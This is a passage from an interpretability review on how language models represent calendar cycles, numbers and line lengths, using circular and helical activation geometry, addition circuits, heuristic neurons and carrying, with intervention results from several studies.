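The last two rows don't fit well with the idea that the model turns a circle. Four months after January and four months after November require the same turn, and a circle has no break between December and January. The comparison is a little unfair because questions that run past the end of the cycle also have larger steps on average. But even among questions with steps of up to one cycle, most errors came from those that ran past the end.

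To find where the model combines the month with the number of steps, the researchers searched for a small set of directions that carries each one. The search adjusts the directions until copying their contents from one prompt to another changes the answer correctly. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from "June" to "December".

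At the last token, just before the small network in layer 18, swapping the starting month succeeded 93.4 per cent of the time, and swapping the number of steps succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time. Just after that network, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but swapping the answer as a whole now succeeded 85.2 per cent of the time. Weekdays and hours showed the same change at the same layer, as did ordinary addition, although its two inputs were harder to separate. The small network therefore appears to combine the inputs.

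If the model computed the answer by rotating a circle, the answer should lie on a circle at this point. The researchers found circles throughout the layers at the word for the starting day or month. At the last token, however, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25.

This absence is weaker evidence than it looks, because they searched only the five directions of greatest variation. Engels and colleagues had also seen no circle of answers among such directions until they subtracted the effects of the inputs. In their similar analysis of Llama 3 8B on the months task, a circle of answers explained about 9 per cent of the variation at layer 19. The search could therefore have missed a circle of that size near layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B.

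Moving activations between tasks provides better evidence. Feucht and colleagues took the part of the activation that carries the answer to "6+8=" and inserted it while the model was processing a question about months. If the model normally represents a number at that stage, it should then convert 14 into a month. It typically answered "February", whatever the question had asked. At layer 18, the success rate for months was about the same as the model's normal accuracy on such questions.

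They also did the reverse, moving the answer part from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, and the model wrote "14". On a circle of twelve months, 14 and 2 are the same point. The model also gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, though both lead to March. The transfer worked in over 60 per cent of cases, counting outputs that were exactly 100 too high as successes, and it never made the model write a month.

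Many of the model's mistakes come after the addition, when it has to convert the total to a month. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 10 + 20 = 30, which should become June. On month questions that the model got wrong, moving the activation into an ordinary addition problem still produced the correct total 63 per cent of the time.

The addition involves circles of numbers, which the model also uses for ordinary sums. Their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, not 7, 12 or 24. This is the sense in which the model adds in base 10. On the circle with period 10, six is at 216 degrees and eight is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, which is a full turn plus the 144 degrees for 4, the last digit of 14. The last digit doesn't determine the month, because totals of 4, 14 and 24 should give April, February and December. A circle with period 20 can separate 4 from 14, and one with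 period 50 can separate 4 from 24. The periods also fit the outputs that were 100 too high, since all six divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle.

In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the layer's small network, perform most of this computation. The researchers picked them because they write mainly into the directions that carry the answer to ordinary sums. The neurons that passed the same test for months and weekdays were all among the 28. Setting the 28 to zero reduced accuracy from 81 to 37 per cent on months, from 92 to 41 on weekdays and from 95 to 24 on ordinary addition. Keeping the 28 and setting the rest of the small network's neurons to zero left accuracy at 78, 90 and 86 per cent. The calendar tasks in these tests used steps of up to one cycle. The 28 neurons fall into groups according to the period at which their responses repeat. A neuron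 with period 10, for instance, responds to 16:00 as it does to 06:00.

Later layers may use more than the number circles. When Feucht and colleagues changed the total by setting the circles directly, they had to enlarge the circles tenfold to get clear results. Even then, the edit mostly failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January".

They did not analyse how the model turns 14 into February. It could subtract 12, or it could have learned a list in which 2, 14 and 26 all lead to February. Accuracy on months was 100 per cent for totals up to 12, 68 per cent for totals from 13 to 24 and 31 per cent for totals from 25 to 36. That pattern looks more like a learned list that is most reliable for small numbers than a general rule for subtracting 12.

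### Which number is Monday?

Weekdays have no standard numbering, unlike months, which people number in dates. If we count Monday as 1, "three days after Wednesday" becomes 3 + 3 = 6. When Feucht and colleagues moved the answer from such questions into ordinary sums, the results were consistently 4 too high, so 6 came out as 10. The model seems to number Monday as 5 and Saturday as 10, and to adjust for this when it names the day.

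In a different experiment, where the researchers set the number circles directly, counting Saturday as 0 gave the best results. The two numberings agree if the model keeps only the last digit of the total, because Saturday, Sunday and Monday are 10, 11 and 12 in one and 0, 1 and 2 in the other. The researchers call this part of their results messy and don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

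This resembles the shifted assignments that an evenly spaced weekday ring allows, and a shift of 4 is just as harmless because the output undoes it. Weekday arithmetic works equally well whether Monday is 1 or 5, so the links to the names of the days must determine which number goes with which day. But the model numbers the months from January as 1, probably because people write them that way.

### How far the two studies conflict

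Engels and colleagues changed the activation at the starting day or month and found the strongest effect in the early layers, while Feucht and colleagues found the addition at the last token, in layer 18. Both sets of results can be correct if the model takes the starting month from a circle, converts it to a number, adds, and later puts the answer on a circle.

The results support each other to some extent. When the first team moved a month's point in Llama 3 8B, they replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average, and the model still gave the answer for the new month. If that model adds numbers as its successor does, it must be able to get the number 8 from August's position on the circle.

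The disagreement is over whether models find the answer with a clock or pizza algorithm on the calendar circle. The evidence is strongly against this for Llama-3.1-8B. The earlier analysis of Llama 3 8B already contained a hint. To account for the model's activations on the months task, Engels and colleagues had to include the total before subtracting 12, so that 2 and 14 count as different. A circuit that turned a circle of months would not need to keep that total. At layer 22, adding the total to the other terms raised the share of variation explained from 81 to 91 per cent.

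Mistral may still use a clock, since Feucht and colleagues tested only one model. Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers on months, 17 were exactly one month too early. This pattern doesn't show whether it uses a clock, because the error could come from rotating too little around the circle or from computing a sum that is one too low.

### Smooth changes near the output

Even if a model doesn't add by rotating the circle, the points between the days could still represent something. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. To test the points between days, they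 then replaced the activation with each of 50 points in turn along the curve from one day to another.

The model's answers changed gradually and in calendar order. Between Monday and Thursday, for example, the probability moved from "Monday" to "Tuesday", then "Wednesday", then "Thursday". When the researchers moved along a straight line instead, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes words unrelated to the task became more likely than any single day.

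They also compared the model's output probabilities for the different answers. These probabilities form a loop too, because the model gives most of the probability left over from its main answer to neighbouring days. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation with distances along the output loop of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. For straight-line distances between activations, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.53. The researchers then started with a path along the output loop and searched for activations that would produce it. The paths they found followed the activation curve much better than a straight line did.

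This is a structural correspondence, and the intervention shows that the model's output depends on it. But the correspondence is between activations and the model's own probabilities for seven words, so it is not yet a correspondence with the days themselves.

Smooth changes are also what one would expect so close to the output. Suppose that Monday is at angle 0 on an even ring, and that the final score for each day's name is $c$ times the cosine of the angle between the activation and that day's point. Then the odds of "Monday" against "Tuesday" at angle $\theta$ are

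$$\exp\big(c\,[\cos\theta - \cos(\theta - 2\pi/7)]\big).$$

With $c = 10$, the odds of Monday over Tuesday are 43 to 1 at Monday's point, 7 to 1 a quarter of the way to Tuesday's, and 1 to 1 at the halfway point. The odds change gradually whether or not any text has produced an activation between the two points. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that in their tasks the concept is also the output, and that they have not yet applied the method to intermediate quantities the model computes.

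### Seven spokes

Gupta and colleagues moved activations round the ring much earlier in the model, at layer 2. They changed the activation at the weekday in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train" and measured the effect at the end of the sentence, mostly in layer 28. As they moved the activation evenly round the ring, the later activations and the output changed little near each day and quickly in between, forming a staircase with seven steps. When they moved the activation at layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly, as it had for Wurgaft and colleagues. The staircase also appeared with questions like those in the earlier study, as long as the change was made in an early layer, so the kind of sentence doesn't explain the difference.

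They also measured how strongly the later activation responds to small changes at each point. Earlier research had found that activations from real text tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect, with sharp boundaries between the regions. Around the weekday ring, there were seven regions of low sensitivity, one at each day, extending inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between the days than at them.

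| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

In two of the models, the contrast is large for movement along the ring. For all directions together, it is only 12 per cent in Llama, and GPT-2 XL has almost none. Part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, but a weaker pattern remained when the researchers excluded those scores.

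If the arcs are part of the representation, some texts should produce activations on them. The most natural candidates are texts that mention a time of day. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moves it towards Tuesday, and they took this as a sign that the circle represents time continuously.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test in Llama with 22 clock times and got shifts in the same directions, but of at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days were between 44 and 60 degrees apart. If a seventh of a turn represented 24 hours, with noon at the day's own point, 10 p.m. would be about 21 degrees past it. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts similar in size to those from clock times. The model encodes the hour almost entirely outside the weekday plane, which contained only 0.2 per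 cent of the variation between hours.

An intervention led to the same conclusion. The researchers took prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. If the ring represented time, a halfway move should shift the predicted time by about 12 hours. The prediction shifted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A change of the same size in the off-ring direction that separates "late" from "early" made the predicted time 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. This is convincing evidence that the arcs don't represent the time of day in any way that this prediction uses.

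A point between two days could also represent uncertainty about which one is meant. The researchers wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the wording favoured each day. As the wording became more even, the activation stayed at about the same angle, that of one of the two days, but moved towards the centre of the circle. With an even split, it was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than when the wording left no doubt about the day. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations were at that day's angle instead. The result is clearest for days two or three apart. The test is weakest for the arcs between neighbouring days, which matter most, because the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly.

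The last test measured the activation for the name of a day in 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in that name. The points were widely scattered, and many appeared to lie between the days. To see why, the researchers replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six. The words before the day mostly shifted all seven points together, without rotating the ring. Subtracting this shift reduced the typical scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius and revealed seven separate clusters.

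Because the excerpts stop at the day, this test can't detect information that comes later. In "Tuesday night", the activation at "Tuesday" cannot depend on "night". The test also covers only the names of the days. In Mistral, Engels and colleagues found that "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January, so the arcs are not completely empty. But "weekend" is a separate concept, and its position doesn't show that a point slightly nearer Sunday would mean anything different.

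Gupta and colleagues say they don't know what causes the regions of low sensitivity, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks activations that text produces. They add that the high sensitivity between the days might depend on how they fitted the curve. They also caution that the results may not carry over to colour or other continuous quantities, because a concept with only seven values is especially likely to have seven separate states.

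### What labels for single days get right

Seven labels, one for each day, explain much of this evidence, including why moving Monday's point to Thursday's changes the answer and why small movements around a day have little effect. The results on uncertainty also fit the direction view, since a less certain sentence puts the activation less far along a single day's direction, as if the model represented that day with less confidence. These results don't fit the idea that the model adds a half-strength Monday to a half-strength Wednesday, because that sum would lie at Tuesday's angle.

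In Shea's terms, the weekday points at the early layers look more like a nominal system, such as Revere's lanterns, than an organised family. They would have an exploited structural correspondence only if their order or spacing helped explain the model's success, but seven well-separated points in any order could pass all the tests at those layers.

The spacing could still matter in the step that converts a month to a number. To test this, one could move the starting month halfway between July and August in an early layer, ask for the month six months later, and read the total after layer 18. The total should be near 13.5 if the conversion uses position on the circle smoothly, and close to 13 or 14 if it works like a list. The staircase for weekdays makes the list more likely, but the researchers measured it in later activations and output words, not in a total.

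Labels explain less near the output. When the model's main answer is "Tuesday", it also gives more probability to "Wednesday" than to "Friday". We can predict this from the order of the points on the late curve but not from the label "Tuesday", and moving along that curve changes the probabilities in the same order. However, giving some probability to a neighbouring day doesn't help the model answer a question that has one correct day, so no one has yet shown that this order explains any success.

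The number circles are therefore the best case for an exploited correspondence in these tasks. Their angles add as numbers do, the same neurons handle calendar questions and ordinary sums, and removing those neurons makes the model fail at both. Other questions might strengthen the case for the calendar circles. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that count backwards or ask how far apart two months are. To count the months from July to September, a model has to compare the two, and the angle between their points would give it the answer directly.

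## Number helices and addition in language models

The number circles that Llama-3.1-8B uses for calendar questions are part of its general representation of numbers. On one account, language models place each number on several circles and a line, and add by combining angles. Other researchers describe the same models' arithmetic as a collection of rules of thumb, or as separate sums for each digit. Much of the evidence fits all three descriptions, but they differ on what happens when a sum carries from one column to the next.

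### A line and four circles

A point on an ordinary helix goes round a circle while it moves steadily along a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted a generalised helix, with one line and several circles, to the activations for numbers. It gives the number $a$ the position

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,\big[a,\ \cos(2\pi a/T_1),\ \sin(2\pi a/T_1),\ \dots,\ \cos(2\pi a/T_k),\ \sin(2\pi a/T_k)\big]^{\top},$$

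where each $T$ is a period and the matrix $C$, which they fitted to the data, places these coordinates in activation space. With periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, there are nine coordinates.

They chose the periods partly by looking for repeating patterns in the activations, which *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already linked to addition. Such patterns are weak evidence by themselves. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same periods in the frequencies of numbers in ordinary text, without any model. They also trained an older kind of recurrent network and a transformer on the same text. The recurrent network had the stronger pattern at period 10, but a linear probe recovered a number's last digit from it no better than chance. The average positions for the ten digits differed, but the individual numbers were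 too scattered to separate.

Kantamneni and Tegmark's interventions are therefore more important than the patterns. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, of which the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. To test the helix, they might run a model on 20 + 45, replace the activation at "20" with the helix's point for 37, and measure how much the score for "82" rises. The table gives the largest average rise at any layer of GPT-J for the helix and three other replacements, as a percentage of the largest rise from inserting the model's real activation for the number.

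| Task | Helix | Circles without the line | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| Subtracting 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| Multiplying by 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| Dividing by 5 and rounding down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |

The "nine main directions" are those along which the activations vary most. With the same number of coordinates, the helix does better than these directions on addition and subtraction but worse on multiplication and division, so the activations contain some structure that the helix does not capture.

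The helix doesn't seem flexible enough to fit just any data. When Kantamneni and Tegmark shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no useful effect. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the unshuffled numbers still worked on the rest. Removing the helix's directions from GPT-J's activations damaged addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

The sinusoidal pattern in number embeddings is common but may not be universal. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built from sines and cosines decode numbers almost perfectly from the embeddings of several models, but that OLMo 2 32B does not fit the pattern.

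### Adding 37 and 45

On each circle, the angle for the sum is the sum of the two angles, as in the clock algorithm that small networks use:

| Period | Angle for 37 | Angle for 45 | Sum, ignoring full turns | Answers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even numbers |
| 5 | 144° | 0° | 144° | Numbers ending in 2 or 7 |
| 10 | 252° | 180° | 72° | Numbers ending in 2 |
| 100 | 133.2° | 162° | 295.2° | 82 and 182 |

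In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, the nine-coordinate helix for the sum worked better as a replacement for the last token's activation than the activation's top 27 principal components did.

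Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the helices for $a$ and $b$ into a helix for $a+b$. They suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities, which require multiplying coordinates of $a$ by coordinates of $b$. Their evidence for the helix for $a+b$ was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B.

Feucht and colleagues found that the multiplication in that model may come from its neurons, each of which multiplies two quantities. On calendar questions, in about 17 of the 28 neurons that do most of the adding, one quantity depends on the starting month, day or hour and the other depends on the number of steps. In ordinary sums, however, both quantities depend on both numbers, so it is unclear whether the model uses the identities there.

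### Why one circle is not enough

The circle with period 100 gives 82 as the only possible answer below 100, so the others may look redundant. But on that circle 82 and 83 are only 3.6 degrees apart, and a little noise could swap them. The shorter periods separate them. Suppose that each circle adds to a candidate's score the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the total, and that all four circles count equally:

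| Candidate | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 83 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 84 | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 87 | 0.95 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.05 |
| 92 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.81 |
| 182 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The strongest wrong answers below 100 are now 72 and 92, which are tied. This fits GPT-J's mistakes. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low 45.7 per cent of the time and 10 too high 27.9 per cent of the time. Answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, so forgotten carries probably don't explain them. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead suggest that GPT-J goes wrong when it turns the helix into an answer, and that a bias towards smaller numbers explains why its answers are more often too low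 than too high.

### What the line adds

The four circles cannot distinguish 82 from 182, because every period divides 100. The line can, even if it is off by ten, because it still shows which of the two is nearer to the answer. But it is too imprecise for the model to add with the line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, and the fit was almost perfect. When they added pairs of numbers by adding their positions along the line, the nearest number was the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for totals up to 100, while GPT-J got over 80 per cent right.

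The line also helps with the assignment question. Suppose we had the points for 0 to 99 but not their labels. If there were only circles, we could shift all the labels round by any amount, or reverse them, without changing any distance between numbers. This leaves 200 possible pairings of labels with points. The line has two ends, so only two pairings remain, forwards and backwards. Addition rules out the backwards one, which would turn 0 + 0 = 0 into 99 + 99 = 99.

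We could also start from addition instead of distances. Circles whose periods divide 100 can only add modulo 100, and 40 relabellings preserve that. Only one preserves ordinary addition, where 60 + 50 is 110 rather than 10. Something in the model must therefore distinguish 110 from 10. It could be the line, or the neurons Kantamneni and Tegmark found whose effects on the answer repeat every 200. In their replacement test, the circles did almost as well without the line, but the test only replaced numbers below 100, so it doesn't settle which the model uses.

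### Rules of thumb

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes arithmetic in four models, including GPT-J, as a "bag of heuristics". One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those answers. Other neurons respond when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, when its digits follow a pattern, or when the two numbers in the problem are the same. For 226 − 68, many neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, and no single neuron determines the answer.

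For each operation, they took the 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers and matched 91 per cent of them to at least one such rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on the questions that rule covered from 95 per cent to 66 per cent on average, and reduced accuracy on other questions by less. They conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise answers, and that Fourier features only partly explain how the models do arithmetic.

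We would also expect single neurons that read a helix to follow many of these rules, so finding such neurons doesn't count against the helix. A neuron that is active when the angle at period 10 is close to 72 degrees gets the label "the answer ends in 2". A neuron that is active only when the cosine at period 100, measured from 82's position, is above 0.9 gets the label "the answer is between 75 and 89".

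The accounts differ on how the neurons should be related. If the model uses a collection of separate rules, the neuron for answers ending in 2 need not be related to the one for answers ending in 3. If it uses circles, the neurons for one period should push in different directions around the same circle, and their contributions should add up to a vector that points at the answer. Feucht and colleagues found this in the 28 neurons. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 each added up to a vector pointing approximately at 22's position on their own circle. When the researchers removed the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, as expected from the scores for 82 and 83 in the table.

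This is the best evidence so far that a set of heuristic neurons can carry out a more general method, but it covers only addition in one layer of one model. The bag of heuristics still better describes multiplication and division. It also better describes neurons that respond when the two numbers are equal, which the helix for the total cannot explain.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* that the same heuristic neurons in Llama models handle bare sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one form but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected over 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions. This result doesn't favour either account, because copying the activations of neurons that carry the answer should correct the output whether or not those neurons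 form circles.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that models represent each digit of a number on a separate circle. They trained probes to place each digit at one of ten points on a circle. The probes recovered all the digits of a number 91 per cent of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92 per cent in Mistral 7B. A probe trained to read the whole number from one circle of 2,000 points succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time.

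The circle for the last digit is the helix's circle with period 10. The circle for the tens digit puts every number from 30 to 39 at 108 degrees, while the helix's period-100 circle spreads them from 108 to 140.4 degrees. A probe could hardly distinguish these two circles, because turning the period-100 circle back by 16.2 degrees and rounding to the nearest tenth of a turn gives the right tens digit for every number from 0 to 99. The margin is only 1.8 degrees for numbers ending in 0 or 9, so if the model has a period-100 circle, the probe's mistakes should cluster at those numbers.

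Levy and Geva also use the models' errors as evidence. When Llama 3 8B adds seven numbers, most of its wrong answers are off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, which suggests that the model got one digit wrong. But a helix also makes errors of 10 likely, as the scores for 82 and 92 show.

Their intervention has the same limitation. They turned the tens digit's circle by half a turn, which should change 375 to 325, but half a turn at period 100 would change the last two digits in the same way. The model produced the exact intended number 10 to 15 per cent of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A comparable edit along a line worked less than 1 per cent of the time, so the circles do affect the output.

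### Carrying as a test

To compute 37 + 45, a digit code adds the tens digits 3 and 4 to get 7, then carries 1 from the units column to get 8. The circle with period 100 needs no separate carry, because the units digits already place 37 further round than 30 and 45 further round than 40.

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, ran an experiment that could distinguish a pure digit code from a digit code combined with a period-100 circle. They identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. While Llama 3 8B computed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 347 + 415 = 762. A pure digit code should then produce 572. If the model also has a period-100 circle that still encodes 78, it should slightly favour 582, because 82 is closer to 78 than 72 is.

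Across 200 such pairs, answers like 572 gained much more probability than answers like 582. This supports a digit code with a separate mechanism for carrying. The averages aren't conclusive, because the two accounts make the same prediction whenever the new last digit is within four of the old one. Separate results for pairs where the last digit drops by six or more would help distinguish them. Baeumel and colleagues also suggest that many heuristics are fragments of digit circuits, since a neuron for answers from 900 to 999 is also a neuron for a hundreds digit of 9.

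The clearest account of carrying comes from a model that writes one digit at a time. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, asked Qwen3-4B to add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the leftmost digit first, so it must estimate each carry before it has written the columns that produce it. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a continuous quantity and rounds it down:

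$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \dots, \qquad \text{carry} = \lfloor \Phi + \text{noise} \rfloor.$$

Here $r_1$ is the total of the next column to the right, $r_2$ the total of the one after that, and so on. For the tens digit of 37 + 45, $\Phi$ is 12/10, or 1.2, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 7 + 1 = 8. For 37 + 42, $\Phi$ is 0.9. The carry should be 0, but a small upward error in $\Phi$ would make it 1 and turn 79 into 89.

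Qwen's mistakes were concentrated where $\Phi$ was close to a whole number, which is consistent with noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05. With that much noise, the chance of a wrong carry would be about 2 per cent for 37 + 42 and about 1 in 30,000 for 37 + 45. When Wen and colleagues pushed activations in the last layer towards a higher or lower carry, the digit the model wrote changed. Activations near a threshold needed a smaller push.

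Qwen seems to combine a digit code with a graded signal for the carry. In its last layer, the points for 0 and 9 are far apart, so the digits do not form a circle there. Earlier layers, which are further from the output, may arrange them differently. The difference from Llama may also come from tokenization, since Llama reads and writes any number up to 999 as a single token.

None of these results fully explains addition. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) objects that no one has yet found a circuit in which changing one digit also updates the carry correctly and leaves the rest of the calculation intact. The known circuits may therefore be incidental to how models add. The swaps by Feucht and colleagues don't answer this objection, because they replaced the whole total and left no carry to update.

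### Numbers, remainders and numerals

On the period-10 circle, 2, 12, 82 and 182 share the point at 72 degrees, so the point doesn't stand for any one of them. Its most natural content is that the number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 10. Each circle can represent a remainder in this way while all the circles and the line together represent a single number, much as several grid modules together can fix one position in a room.

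Treating each part as having its own content also helps to describe some errors. If the period-10 circle represents a last digit of 7 and the period-2 circle represents an even number, no number fits both. At least one circle misrepresents its remainder, even though the combination doesn't represent any particular wrong number. Levy and Geva may have created such states when they added 5 to the last digit, because this switches a number between even and odd and they did not adjust a separate period-2 circle.

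It is harder to tell whether the model represents numbers or numerals, the written signs for them. "37" and "thirty-seven" are different numerals for the same number. The periods of 2, 5 and 10 clearly reflect decimal notation, but that doesn't mean they represent numerals, because the remainder when 37 is divided by 10 is a property of the number in any notation. Decimal notation explains why a model represents that remainder and not the remainder after dividing by 7.

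Several results suggest that language models represent numbers rather than numerals. The probes that Levy and Geva trained on digits also worked on numbers written as words. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that one linear probe on Mistral-7B recovers the approximate size of numbers in both decimal and scientific notation, although it was much less precise on text from real papers. In the calendar experiments, "August" and "8" lead into the same addition circuit. However, the model may first translate "August" into the numeral 8, as people do when they write dates, so this last result could also fit a representation of numerals.

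Other results show that the way a number is written also matters. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models how similar pairs of numbers were. Numerical distance alone explained 61 per cent of the variation in the answers, and the number of digit edits needed to turn one number into the other explained 21 per cent. The latter figure fell to 16 per cent when the prompt marked the numbers as integers. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, found that accuracy falls substantially when the same arithmetic is written in less common scripts or formats.

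For sums in ordinary notation, it is reasonable to say that the total represents a number, because the model's success depends on how quantities combine and the model can produce either "14" or "February" from the same total. But models' similarity judgements depend partly on spelling, and their ability to calculate doesn't reliably extend to unfamiliar numerals.

### A label for one direction

If an analyst labels the cosine direction at period 2 by the numbers with the highest values on it, the label will be "even numbers". The sine at period 2 is zero for every whole number, so the "circle" is just two points on a line, and the label describes it completely.

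At period 10, the cosine is 1.00 for numbers ending in 0, 0.81 for those ending in 1 or 9, and 0.31 for those ending in 2 or 8. An accurate label for the cosine direction might be "numbers close to a multiple of ten", and a later neuron could use the direction to pick out such numbers. But 82 and 88 have the same cosine, so telling them apart also requires the sine. Labelling the sine as well would still leave out the fact that the angles for 7 and 5 add up to the angle for 2, which is how the circle contributes to the answer 82.

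## Counting characters in a line, and how a point on a curve can be wrong

Language models also use curves for quantities that the text never states. In text wrapped to a fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings, a model can predict where a line will end only if it keeps track of the line's length so far. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. It also describes a way to make the model do this incorrectly, so it is a good case for asking when a point on a curve misrepresents something.

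### The task

One of their prompts has lines of up to 50 characters and stops partway through a line, at "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs 4 and fits.

People can see how much room is left, but the model receives a list of token numbers that don't indicate how long each token is. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines. Haiku usually predicts the line breaks correctly by the third line, for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

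### A curve of counts

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 characters since the last line break. The averages lie along one winding curve, and six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation among them. In the first three dimensions the curve looks like a helix.

Although a linear probe recovers the count accurately, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, representing the counts along a straight line would be impractical. Neighbouring counts have to be far enough apart to be told apart despite noise, and with 150 of them on a line, the vector for the last would have to be enormously longer than the vector for the first. Giving each count its own dimension would separate them but use far too many dimensions. The curve is a compromise in which each count is close to its neighbours and well separated from the rest.

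The compromise also gives the curve ripples. The cosine between the vectors for two counts is high when the counts are close, falls below zero as they move apart, and then rises above zero again. Ideally it would be zero for all other pairs, but six dimensions are too few for that. A sharp pulse built from only a few sine waves has similar ripples on either side. Sines and cosines also describe the curve itself fairly well, so it resembles several circles with different periods, like those in the number helix.

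To check that Haiku uses the curve, the researchers removed the curve's six dimensions from an early layer. This greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. They also edited the count in the "aluminum" prompt, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count. Editing only these six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

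T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models. The curve was much less orderly in GPT-2 models, which predicted at most 20 per cent of the line breaks.

### Measuring the space left

Line-break tokens represent the width of the line they end on a separate curve, which attention heads compare with the curve for the current character count. The two curves are only weakly aligned in the residual stream, where Gurnee and colleagues found that the cosine between a count's vector and a width's vector is never more than about 0.25. The matrices of one such head, which they call a boundary head, shift one curve along the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, with a cosine close to 1.

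If we treat the curves as sets of circles, the head's score for a count $i$ and a width $k$ is roughly

$$s(i,k) = \sum_m c_m \cos\big(w_m(k - i - \varepsilon)\big),$$

where $w_m$ is the frequency of each circle, $c_m$ is a positive weight and $\varepsilon$ is how far the head slides the curves. The score is highest when $\varepsilon$ characters are left, whatever the width. Straight lines would not allow this, because the head could only multiply the two positions. A count of 42 in a line of 50 would then score 2,100, while a count of 60 in a line of 150 would score 9,000, even though that line has 90 characters left.

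One boundary head cannot measure the remaining space precisely, because it gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left. Haiku combines several heads with different offsets. Each head's output lies almost on a line, but their sum traces a two-dimensional curve on which the possible amounts of remaining space are evenly spread. Editing this curve changed whether the model predicted a line break.

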